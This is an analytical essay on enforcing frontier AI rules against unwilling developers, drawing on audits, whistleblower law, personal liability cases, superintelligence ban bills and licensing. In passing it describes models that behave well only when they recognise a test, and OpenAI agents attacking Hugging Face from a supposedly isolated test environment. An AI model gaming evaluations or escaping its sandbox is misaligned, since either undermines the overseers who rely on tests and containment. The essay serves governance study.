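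Road tests led regulators to discover Volkswagen's diesel emissions cheating, which their standard test had missed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from a few diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. The engineers published their odd results in 2014, and Californian and federal officials investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted the deception only when the officials threatened to withhold approval of its next year's models. Fines, settlements and buybacks have cost it more than €30 billion.

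The penalty was far more than the company could have hoped to gain, but it did not deter the company. A firm that calculates its risks would have broken the rules only if it thought its concealment would probably work.

An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to behave well whenever it appears to be under test, or the model might learn this without anyone intending it. Models already sometimes recognise evaluations, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks, even when the developer is honest. Outsiders also can't get hold of a model that a developer keeps for internal use, whereas the engineers in West Virginia could get hold of the cars.

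### Compulsory audits and a proposal for better ones

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, each developer must hire an auditor with frontier safety expertise every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may insist that the auditor read the documents on the developer's premises and take no notes.

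This is better than the old system in Gujarat in some ways, because the report has to explain its methods and the lead auditor has to sign it. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year. If only five developers buy these audits, an auditor who offends one of them could lose a fifth of the market. The ban on financial interests also does not exclude an auditor who shares the developer's beliefs, so a firm run by successionists could look for one.

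The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. Since the Act mainly requires a developer to follow its own framework, a firm that promised little could pass easily. The state receives only a redacted copy of the report, while the developer keeps the full one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would have access to staff, training processes and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives the auditor more private information and relies less on the company's word. An auditor could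 rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so existing audits, and those that might exist soon, depend partly on the firm's honesty. These audits can catch carelessness and make lying harder, but they cannot yet provide assurance about a developer determined to deceive auditors.

The proposal takes the problem in Gujarat seriously. It calls for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, which gives them expertise but also a possible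 interest in demand for audits.

### Employees who report their employer

Employees already know what an auditor has to find out. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 became public. Employees revealed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

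Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study of discovered frauds, employees revealed 41% of those in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways too, but *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the same Act brought in more lawsuits, and that more of them ended in settlements, so the extra claims were not mainly frivolous.

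SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. If it paid them 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the SEC does in large cases, the $1 million cap would limit the reward to $300,000, which is poor compensation for losing a career at a frontier developer. The same share of the EU's maximum fine in the running example would be $150 million to $450 million. A low cap on fines therefore weakens detection as well as punishment.

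The law's protection against retaliation is also narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and Illinois uses the same definition. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies and weakened its safeguards. An engineer in another department who found a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, but much dangerous conduct would not be a breach under SB 53.

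An ideologically opposed firm can also reduce the number of people who might report a violation. Suppose each employee who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 63% if 100 people know, but 10% if only ten do. The firm could lower the chance further by hiring only people who share its ideology, or by using AI for work that people now do. But it is hard to build a frontier model with ten people, and the regulator needs only one employee to change their mind and report the violation.

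### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October 2026, which was based on reporting in The New York Times. When one of those Democrats had asked OpenAI about the attack in August, the company's answer did not mention the warnings.

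The same letter concerned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had fired around the start of October. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more specific reason. These details come from the Associated Press account in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

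The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

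More details have come out since, though not from OpenAI. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, the other group investigating the attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs. They deny sharing any confidential information outside the company.

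Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to keep its designs secret, since a hostile government might want them, and disappearing messages make an investigation harder. But safety researchers need to discuss their work with outsiders, and a company can always find a confidentiality rule that covers the conversation. Without the messages, nobody outside the company can judge whether OpenAI's reason was sound.

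Whoever is right, someone at OpenAI who now thinks of calling an outside expert will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs. SB 53 may not reassure her. Even if her job qualifies her for its protection, the law covers reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, not reports to METR or Redwood. Going straight to the attorney general is legally safer, but many people would consider it a much bigger step than talking to another researcher.

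### Chips and electricity

An unwilling firm has least control over the physical side of its work. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip can sustain very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a training run of that size would keep about 11,600 chips busy for 100 days. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 23 megawatts, as much as nearly 20,000 American homes.

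A firm can hardly build a large computing cluster in secret. The chipmaker has sales records, the utility has meter readings, and satellites can photograph the buildings. If a developer refused to register in New York, this evidence could show that it was probably large enough to be required to. The developer could hide more by buying through intermediaries, generating its own power or spreading the work over several sites, though each of these costs money and involves more people who might talk.

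It is hard to tell from this evidence whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Some of the worst violations also need little computing power. A developer can strip the safeguards from a finished model with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it, and skipping a test uses none. Controls built into the chips might one day reveal more.

Physical evidence is more useful for checking what the firm reports. If meter readings imply that 12,000 chips are busy and the firm's records account for 7,000, an inspector can ask about the other 5,000.

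### Making refusal expensive

If a developer refuses to answer a regulator's questions, the regulator doesn't need an informant to notice. The law can therefore make withholding information a violation in itself, with a nearly certain penalty.

That penalty has to be large. Suppose a developer has committed a violation that carries a fine of F. If it opens its records, it will certainly pay F. If it refuses, it pays a smaller fine, f, for refusing, and the regulator still has a chance, p, of discovering the violation some other way. A calculating firm opens its records only if:

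f > (1 − p)F

If the fine for a violation is $1.5 billion and the chance of discovery is one in three, the fine for refusing to cooperate must exceed $1 billion. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register is far below that. The EU's AI Act could meet the condition because its maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, both for withholding information and for other violations.

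A defiant firm might refuse anyway, and an ideologically opposed one might think keeping the secret is worth the fine. The regulator would still not know what the firm had done, but it would know which firm to investigate and could ask a court for a search warrant.

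## Personal penalties for executives and founders

A fine on a company may have little effect on the person who decided to break the rule. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its handling of users' data. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, paid nothing directly. He owned less than a fifth of the shares, so other shareholders bore most of the cost, but his shares carried enough extra votes that they couldn't dismiss him. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it didn't hold him personally responsible.

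Claims against managers often cost them little personally. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, lets a company repay an executive's legal costs, settlements and fines if he acted in good faith and had no reason to think he was committing a crime. The company can pay his lawyers before anyone knows whether he meets that test. Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of the rest. The policies exclude deliberate crimes, but often only after a court's final judgment, so insurers may still pay for a defence and a settlement. Britain forbids companies to pay their directors' criminal fines or regulatory penalties, but a friendly board could compensate a director by raising his salary.

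A founder sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally. A one-year sentence also takes a year from a billionaire, as it would from anyone else, while a fine that would ruin an ordinary manager may have little effect on a billionaire.

### What the authorities have to prove

| Route | What the authorities must prove | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal liability | The person committed, ordered or helped with the crime, and had the state of mind it requires, such as knowledge or recklessness | Prison or a fine |
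| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) | The company broke certain public-welfare laws, and the officer had the power to prevent or correct it | Up to a year in prison under food and drug law |
| False certification of company accounts (US) | The executive signed a statement knowing that it was false | Up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if wilful |
| Senior managers regime (UK finance) | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it | A fine or a ban from the industry |
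| Ban on serving as a director | Conduct that makes the person unfit, usually after fraud or a company's failure | 2 to 15 years in the UK, up to life in the US |

Direct liability suits a founder who emailed staff an order to skip a safety test. A more careful founder could try to avoid liability by setting a deadline that staff can't meet without skipping the test, then not asking how they met it.

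Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, ignorance is a poor excuse. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Nobody accused him of mishandling food, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion approved jury instructions requiring only that Park had "a responsible relationship to the issue". Park had conceded that as president he was responsible for any result in the company. He also knew that the same employees were largely responsible for sanitation in Philadelphia, where inspectors had already complained. A later appeals ruling added that officers must anticipate the failings of the people they delegate to.

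If an AI law adopted the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that an officer knew about a skipped safety test. The officer could still defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but a founder who controls his company would struggle to argue that.

The doctrine has been harsher in theory than in practice. Park was fined $50 on each count. Marler Blog's *Eighteen cases in forty years* lists every American food prosecution its author could find, including those that relied on proof of intent. The current administration is also moving away from crimes that need no proof of a guilty mind. An executive order of May 2025 made such offences "generally disfavored", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), and Faegre Drinker's law firm commentary *Is this the death knell of strict liability crimes* suggests the FDA may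 refer fewer cases to prosecutors as a result.

Certification duties require executives to state personally that something is true. Since 2002 the heads of American public companies have had to certify their companies' accounts. It can still be hard to prove that an executive knew a certification was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, of accounting fraud and false certification, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The Facebook settlement included a similar duty, which required Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was following its new privacy programme. A chief executive who had to certify that his company had run a particular safety test could have the test run, lie or refuse to sign. A refusal would at least alert the regulator. Certifying that the company had followed a framework it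 wrote itself would commit him to much less.

The UK's senior managers regime has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance and hold a written statement of that person's responsibilities, which makes it harder for managers to blame one another. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for inadequate oversight of the system's supplier.

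AI could make this kind of responsibility harder to assign. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators hold people accountable on the assumption that they know the risks and can control them, and that autonomous AI weakens both that knowledge and that control. Lack of knowledge or control is a better excuse for a bank that buys an AI agent than for the developer that built it, and it does not excuse releasing a model that has already failed a test.

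A ban on serving as a director can stop a manager even if he doesn't fear punishment, because other people no longer have to obey him. It works less well against a founder who keeps his shares and can choose a loyal successor. British law bars a banned director from managing a company through someone else, but private conversations between a majority owner and his chief executive are hard to police.

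Current frontier AI laws penalize developers rather than their executives or founders. Regulators elsewhere have looked for ways to hold individuals responsible. For example, the Dutch privacy authority considered holding the directors of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI personally liable.

### Massey Energy and the price of breaking safety rules

Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, a large American coal company, from 2000 to 2010. In 2009 federal inspectors issued 515 citations and orders at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, including 48 orders to remove miners from part of the mine until the company fixed a hazard. The government proposed about $900,000 in fines for the year, equal to roughly three hours of Massey's revenue.

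Massey contested many of the citations. This delayed payment and held off a harsher sanction, because regulators then counted only final citations when deciding whether a mine had a pattern of serious violations. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners. Investigators found that guards had warned people underground when inspectors arrived, and that the company had left hazards out of the records it showed inspectors.

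Alpha Natural Resources bought Massey the next year and agreed to a $209 million package of penalties, compensation and safety spending in exchange for the government not prosecuting the company. By then Blankenship had retired. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of felony charges over statements about Massey's safety record. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The fine equalled about five days of his 2009 pay, which was $17.8 million. Three less senior Massey employees received longer sentences because their convictions were for felonies.

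A Delaware court had also ordered the company to advance Blankenship's legal costs. After his release he called himself a political prisoner and ran for the US Senate.

Prosecutors alleged that Blankenship thought it cheaper to pay fines than to follow the rules, and with fines this small, that was a reasonable calculation. His prison sentence came six years after the explosion, and the law capped it at one year however many people died. The prospect of such a sentence probably added little to what a coal executive in 2009 expected to lose by breaking the rules.

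### Binance and a presidential pardon

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. American prosecutors said he had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao admitted failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, resigned as chief executive and agreed to a $50 million fine.

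Prosecutors asked for three years in prison for Zhao, but in April 2024 the judge gave him four months. He kept his stake in Binance, which made up most of a fortune that Forbes estimated at $33 billion that year. His fine was about 0.15% of that fortune. The case did remove him from the company's management, which a fine on Binance alone would not have done.

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House described the prosecution as part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed to a $2 billion investment in Binance that an Abu Dhabi fund had made using a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company. Zhao had already served his sentence, but other founders could reasonably conclude that a conviction might be temporary if they stayed rich and their industry gained political support.

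### He Jiankui and punishment after the fact

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this but set no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found him guilty of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. By then the twins were more than a year old, and a third child had been born from the same project.

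He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research. Two years later he told a Japanese newspaper that he was proud to have helped families who wanted healthy children. China has made it a crime to implant edited embryos, with sentences of up to seven years.

He Jiankui faced no clear threat of prison when he acted, so his case is poor evidence on whether a threat would have stopped him. It is more useful as an example of someone who valued the forbidden outcome and kept it. An AI founder who published a dangerous model's weights would be in the same position. The police would have a better chance of stopping a large training run, which is hard to hide, than of stopping a project like He's, which needed only a small team and a fertility clinic.

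### Does personal liability change what companies do?

Cases like these cover only executives whom prosecutors caught, so they can't show how many others obeyed the law because they feared prison.

One of the cleaner measurements of how personal liability affects managers comes from a study of nineteenth-century New England banks by the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran. Bankers who married after their states passed laws protecting married women's property had less to lose if their banks failed, because creditors could no longer take their wives' wealth. Banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was stronger where the wife had brought more money to the marriage. This is good evidence that personal exposure makes managers more careful, but it covers only financial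 exposure among bankers who were seeking profit.

Evidence on criminal punishment is weaker. The Campbell review of corporate deterrence found no significant average effect on individual managers, but an earlier experiment by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson suggests that the effect might depend on a person's moral views. They asked business students and executives whether they would commit corporate crimes in hypothetical situations. People with strong moral objections refused whatever the penalty, while the threat of punishment mattered to people whose objections were weak. This fits a calculating firm well, but nobody in the experiment thought that committing the crime was a moral duty.

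In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the senior managers regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey did not measure whether they broke fewer rules.

### Bills that would make building superintelligence a crime

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would go much further than any current AI law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid anyone to build or deploy a system that beats humans at most cognitive tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold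 in the state laws, until a new federal department sets rules.

Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. They compare this in their summary with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business.

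The crime is hard to define. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The bill's sponsors have written that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If a court agreed, the leading developers would already be committing a crime. The penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a prosecutor would not always have to prove that anyone intended to build a prohibited system.

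In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The version in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Developing one intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk would be a crime. An individual could get life in prison, and a company could pay up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever was greater.

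Several parts of this draft seem designed for people who reject its purpose. A founder accused of intentional development could not use intended benefits of any kind as a defence, including the claim that AI successors would be better than humans. Each day of continued work would count as a new offence. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the model's weights, code and hardware and normally destroy them. The draft would cover a founder in California who directed prohibited work in London, but not work done entirely outside the UK.

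Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the American bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since called for a shorter bill against AI that builds better AI. In Britain, bills introduced by individual members rarely pass, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support the British bill.

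Legislators have also proposed prison for narrower AI offences. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill could have brought 20 years in prison for importing Chinese AI technology, according to Futurism. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to criminalise developing or supplying chatbots that produce certain harmful content, although RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* notes that the British government preferred regulation.

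### A founder who expects to win

Suppose a founder owns a share s of a company that would gain G by breaking the law. He would pay v of his own money to see the forbidden outcome, and J to avoid the prison sentence. If the chance of conviction is p and the chance that a pardon will then spare him the sentence is z, prison deters him when:

p(1 − z)J > sG + v

The founder in the earlier example owns 20% of a developer that would save $500 million by skipping a safety test, so his share of the gain is $100 million. If he would pay $2 billion to avoid five years in prison and thinks he has a 10% chance of conviction, the expected cost to him is $200 million, which deters him if v is below $100 million. A 50% chance of a pardon would halve that cost to $100 million, which only equals his share of the gain.

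The threat of prison won't deter him if he expects a large enough prize. Suppose he believes that skipping the test raises the company's chance of winning $1 trillion by one percentage point, which is worth another $2 billion to him. His total gain is then $2.1 billion, so he would skip the test even if he were certain to go to prison. A longer sentence adds little if he thinks that courts will soon stop mattering.

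Pardons weaken deterrence more than they would if the chance of getting one were fixed, because that chance depends on whether the project succeeds. A founder whose AI makes him or his country powerful is more likely to be pardoned than one whose AI causes a disaster. A founder may therefore expect to serve his sentence only if he loses the race, when he would have little left to protect.

American presidents can pardon only federal crimes, so a state could reduce the problem of pardons by making the same conduct a crime under its own law, unless Congress stopped it. A pardon also can't restore model weights that a court has already destroyed, so the British draft's confiscation rule is more useful than its life sentence against a founder who might be pardoned.

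Vindication is harder for a legislature to deal with. Someone who expects future generations to honour him may see a trial as a chance to make his case, and a successionist who considers his own death acceptable might regard prison as a modest sacrifice. For him v could exceed any J. But many people who talk boldly about humanity's destiny have never faced a real risk of prison, and some would change their minds if they did.

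Criminal liability might stop a committed founder mainly by making it difficult for him to find help. He needs engineers and investors, most of whom would get a tiny share of the reward, or care much less about the cause, but would serve just as long a sentence. The American bill covers people who fund prohibited systems. The British draft would treat anyone who contributed to a company's offence as having committed it, unless they could show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

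### Blame, caution and talent

Many people think it wrong to imprison someone who neither caused the harm nor knew about it. The Supreme Court accepted in 1943 that food law could burden a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger" (quoted in Bill Marler's *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO*). The usual justification is that a company's president can inspect its warehouse and customers can't. This is a reasonable basis for a small fine or a short ban, but a weak one for 20 years in prison. The objection to imprisonment is weaker if a founder ignored a failed test, because a prosecutor could prove recklessness.

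The objection is stronger against the British draft, which puts the burden of proof on employees. The draft also presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever someone's work materially improves skills such as hacking. That presumption could cover work on most new frontier models, although a prosecutor would still have to show that the accused had handled the risk unreasonably.

Fear of prison may also make executives too cautious. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter found that American companies took fewer risks than British and Canadian ones after the 2002 law on certifying accounts. The law changed much else about how companies were run, so personal liability may explain only part of this. Greater caution is also the purpose of a safety law, if the law applies only to dangerous models. Personal liability, like a duty to report, may do more harm by discouraging managers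 from looking for problems. The British draft tries to prevent this with a self-reporting scheme that would protect people who took prescribed precautions and then reported an accident.

Personal penalties might also lead talented people to refuse the jobs. S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found that after India made independent directors personally liable for some corporate misconduct in 2013, directors became more likely to leave companies with higher legal risks. Some AI workers still want tougher laws. Cappelletti reports that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the American bill.

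If personal penalties drive careful people out first, a developer could end up with managers who don't mind the risk of punishment or who share the founder's beliefs. It could also hire a safety chief to take the blame while the founder kept the power to overrule her. Legislators could discourage this by making whoever controls the company liable, regardless of title, so that the founder could not pass liability to the safety chief.

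## Licences, permits and orders to stop

A developer that skips a required safety test can release its model and then argue about the penalty for years. A licensing system instead requires the developer to satisfy a regulator before it acts, and to stop if the regulator later withdraws permission.

Delay hurts a developer that needs a licence. In the earlier example, putting off a $1.5 billion fine for five years cut its real cost to about $600 million, but a five-year dispute over a licence would keep the model off the market the whole time. The state also has less to prove. The European Commission must show that a developer's precautions were weak before fining it for them. A licensing authority would only have to show that the developer had trained a model above a certain size without permission, and records of chip sales and electricity use might be enough.

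The state still depends on fines and prison against a firm that trains AI models without a licence, unless suppliers cut off the firm's supplies or controls built into its chips stop the training.

### The argument for rules in advance

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply before one. Lawsuits have an advantage because firms usually know more than officials about their own risks, and because courts have to act only when someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. The case for safety rules is stronger when a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or when its victims may never sue because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace.

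In the earlier example, an accident would do $100 billion of harm. A developer with $100 billion spends $900 million on care if it is certain to be sued, but only $400 million if there is a one in four chance that its victims will sue and win. A developer with $25 billion that is certain to be sued also spends $400 million. A licence could require both of the developers spending $400 million to spend $900 million instead.

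The regulator would have to know that this was the right amount. If an accident would do only $10 billion of harm, the developer should spend about $216 million, and the licence would make it waste nearly $470 million. Shavell therefore thought that society should often use both methods. His point about knowledge is a serious objection to licensing frontier AI, because developers understand their models much better than any government does. But the objection depends on firms using what they know to avoid accidents, and a firm that wants the forbidden outcome would not do so.

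### How a licence for frontier AI would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for considering licences. It argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a way to make them comply. Options included requiring a licence to deploy a model, and possibly to develop one, and giving an authority the power to punish violations. The paper's 24 contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not all endorse every claim.

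Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a more detailed version, which they call approval regulation. A developer could need permission before training a model, before publishing its weights, and before letting customers use it over the internet. Mark and Scher draw on how American regulators approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors.

A licensing scheme would first need a threshold to decide which models it covers. Nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with those that take a very large amount of computing power to train. They admit that their definition is too imprecise to put into law, and that better data and methods can produce a leading model with less computing power. A firm could also avoid the regulator by training a model just below the threshold.

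A developer above the threshold would then apply. Its application might state who controls the company, where the chips are, how the company will protect the weights, and which test results would make it stop.

The main part of the application would be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI developer might argue that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, or that it could, but its safeguards prevent this. The regulator could reject the argument without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

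It is unclear what evidence would be enough to grant a licence. Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and there is no agreed way to show that a system more capable than its examiners is safe. A strict regulator might have to refuse every application, which supporters of a pause would welcome, while a lenient one could approve a model on weak evidence.

If the regulator approved the application, it could attach conditions. Anderljung and colleagues describe outcomes ranging from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release, and want developers to repeat their assessments when they discover new abilities. Mark and Scher suggest requiring both protection against the theft of weights and isolation from outside networks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, so an inspector might have to check the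 isolation before such a test began.

The regulator could revoke the licence if the developer broke a condition or new evidence undermined the safety case. The revocation order would also have to cover the model's weights, because otherwise the developer would still have the model. A firm that rejects human safety goals might not want to sell its model, and a licence required only for release would not cover a model the firm kept to itself.

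China comes closest to licensing models. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. The assessment is largely about political and other forbidden content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

American proposals are more tentative. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day, which would take 500 days to match the hypothetical developer's $500 million gain. The bill doesn't explicitly require developers to pass the tests. The ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar is closer to a licence in one respect,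 because of its pause on large models. New York's registration rule requires developers to file information but not to show that their models are safe.

### Whether a licence can depend on beliefs

Regulators in some industries also decide whether the people in charge are fit to hold a licence. British financial regulators check senior managers' honesty, competence and financial soundness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can consider an applicant's character, and must not license a reactor if it thinks doing so would be "inimical" to public health and safety.

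Casino regulators go further. In Nevada, applicants must prove good character, and the state can consider their habits and associates as well as any criminal record. Anyone who acquires more than 10% of the voting shares in a publicly traded casino company must also apply for approval.

A fitness test can reach a founder who would keep control through his shares even if he were banned from serving as a director. In January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported allegations of sexual misconduct against the casino owner Steve Wynn, which he denied. He resigned from Wynn Resorts the next month, while regulators in Nevada and Massachusetts were investigating, and then sold all his shares. The company paid the two states $55 million in fines but kept its licences. But the test was slow. Some of the allegations were years old when the newspaper published them, and regulators acted only after that.

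American law makes it difficult for a regulator to refuse a successionist founder a licence because of his beliefs, which might be its only objection if his record is spotless. In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Arizona couldn't deny Sara Baird a licence to practise law for refusing to say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or a group that advocated overthrowing the government by force. On the same day, the Court let New York ask applicants to its bar whether they had joined such a group intending to further its aim.

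Character tests for licences have sometimes come close to tests of belief. In 1999 Illinois refused a law licence to Matthew Hale, a white supremacist, largely because of his open racism, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. In 2004 a jury convicted him of soliciting the murder of a federal judge. The refusal looks wise in hindsight, but one case isn't enough to show that extreme beliefs reliably predict crimes.

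An AI regulator could more easily defend a licensing decision based on a developer's conduct than one based on its beliefs. It probably couldn't refuse SpaceX a licence on the grounds that Elon Musk called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. It could ask whether the company would stop training if a model failed a test, and who could overrule that decision. Courts allow prosecutors to use a person's statements as evidence of intent, so a regulator might also use a founder's public promise to ignore the rules.

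Questions about conduct also work better in practice, because a belief test mostly catches people who speak openly, and a patient founder would keep quiet. If he falsely promises to stop work when a system fails a safety test, the regulator can revoke his licence once he breaks the promise, without having to work out what he believes.

### When a licence restricts speech

Some of what a developer produces may count as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish encryption software. In 1996 a federal court held that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules, so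 the question remained unsettled.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if courts treated releasing a model as speech, they expect a licensing requirement could survive if the procedure gave developers enough protection. Restricting the publication of AI research would be much harder, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

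The procedural protections could remove much of a licence's advantage. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. If judges applied the same rules to AI, the regulator would again bear the burdens of proof and delay. A training licence is less exposed to this problem than a release licence, because running chips in a data centre communicates nothing. A training licence would also cover a firm that did not plan to release its model.

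Mark and Scher consider administrative law the larger obstacle. Congress would have to give an agency clear authority to license AI. American agencies also often take years to write rules, while developers release new models every few months.
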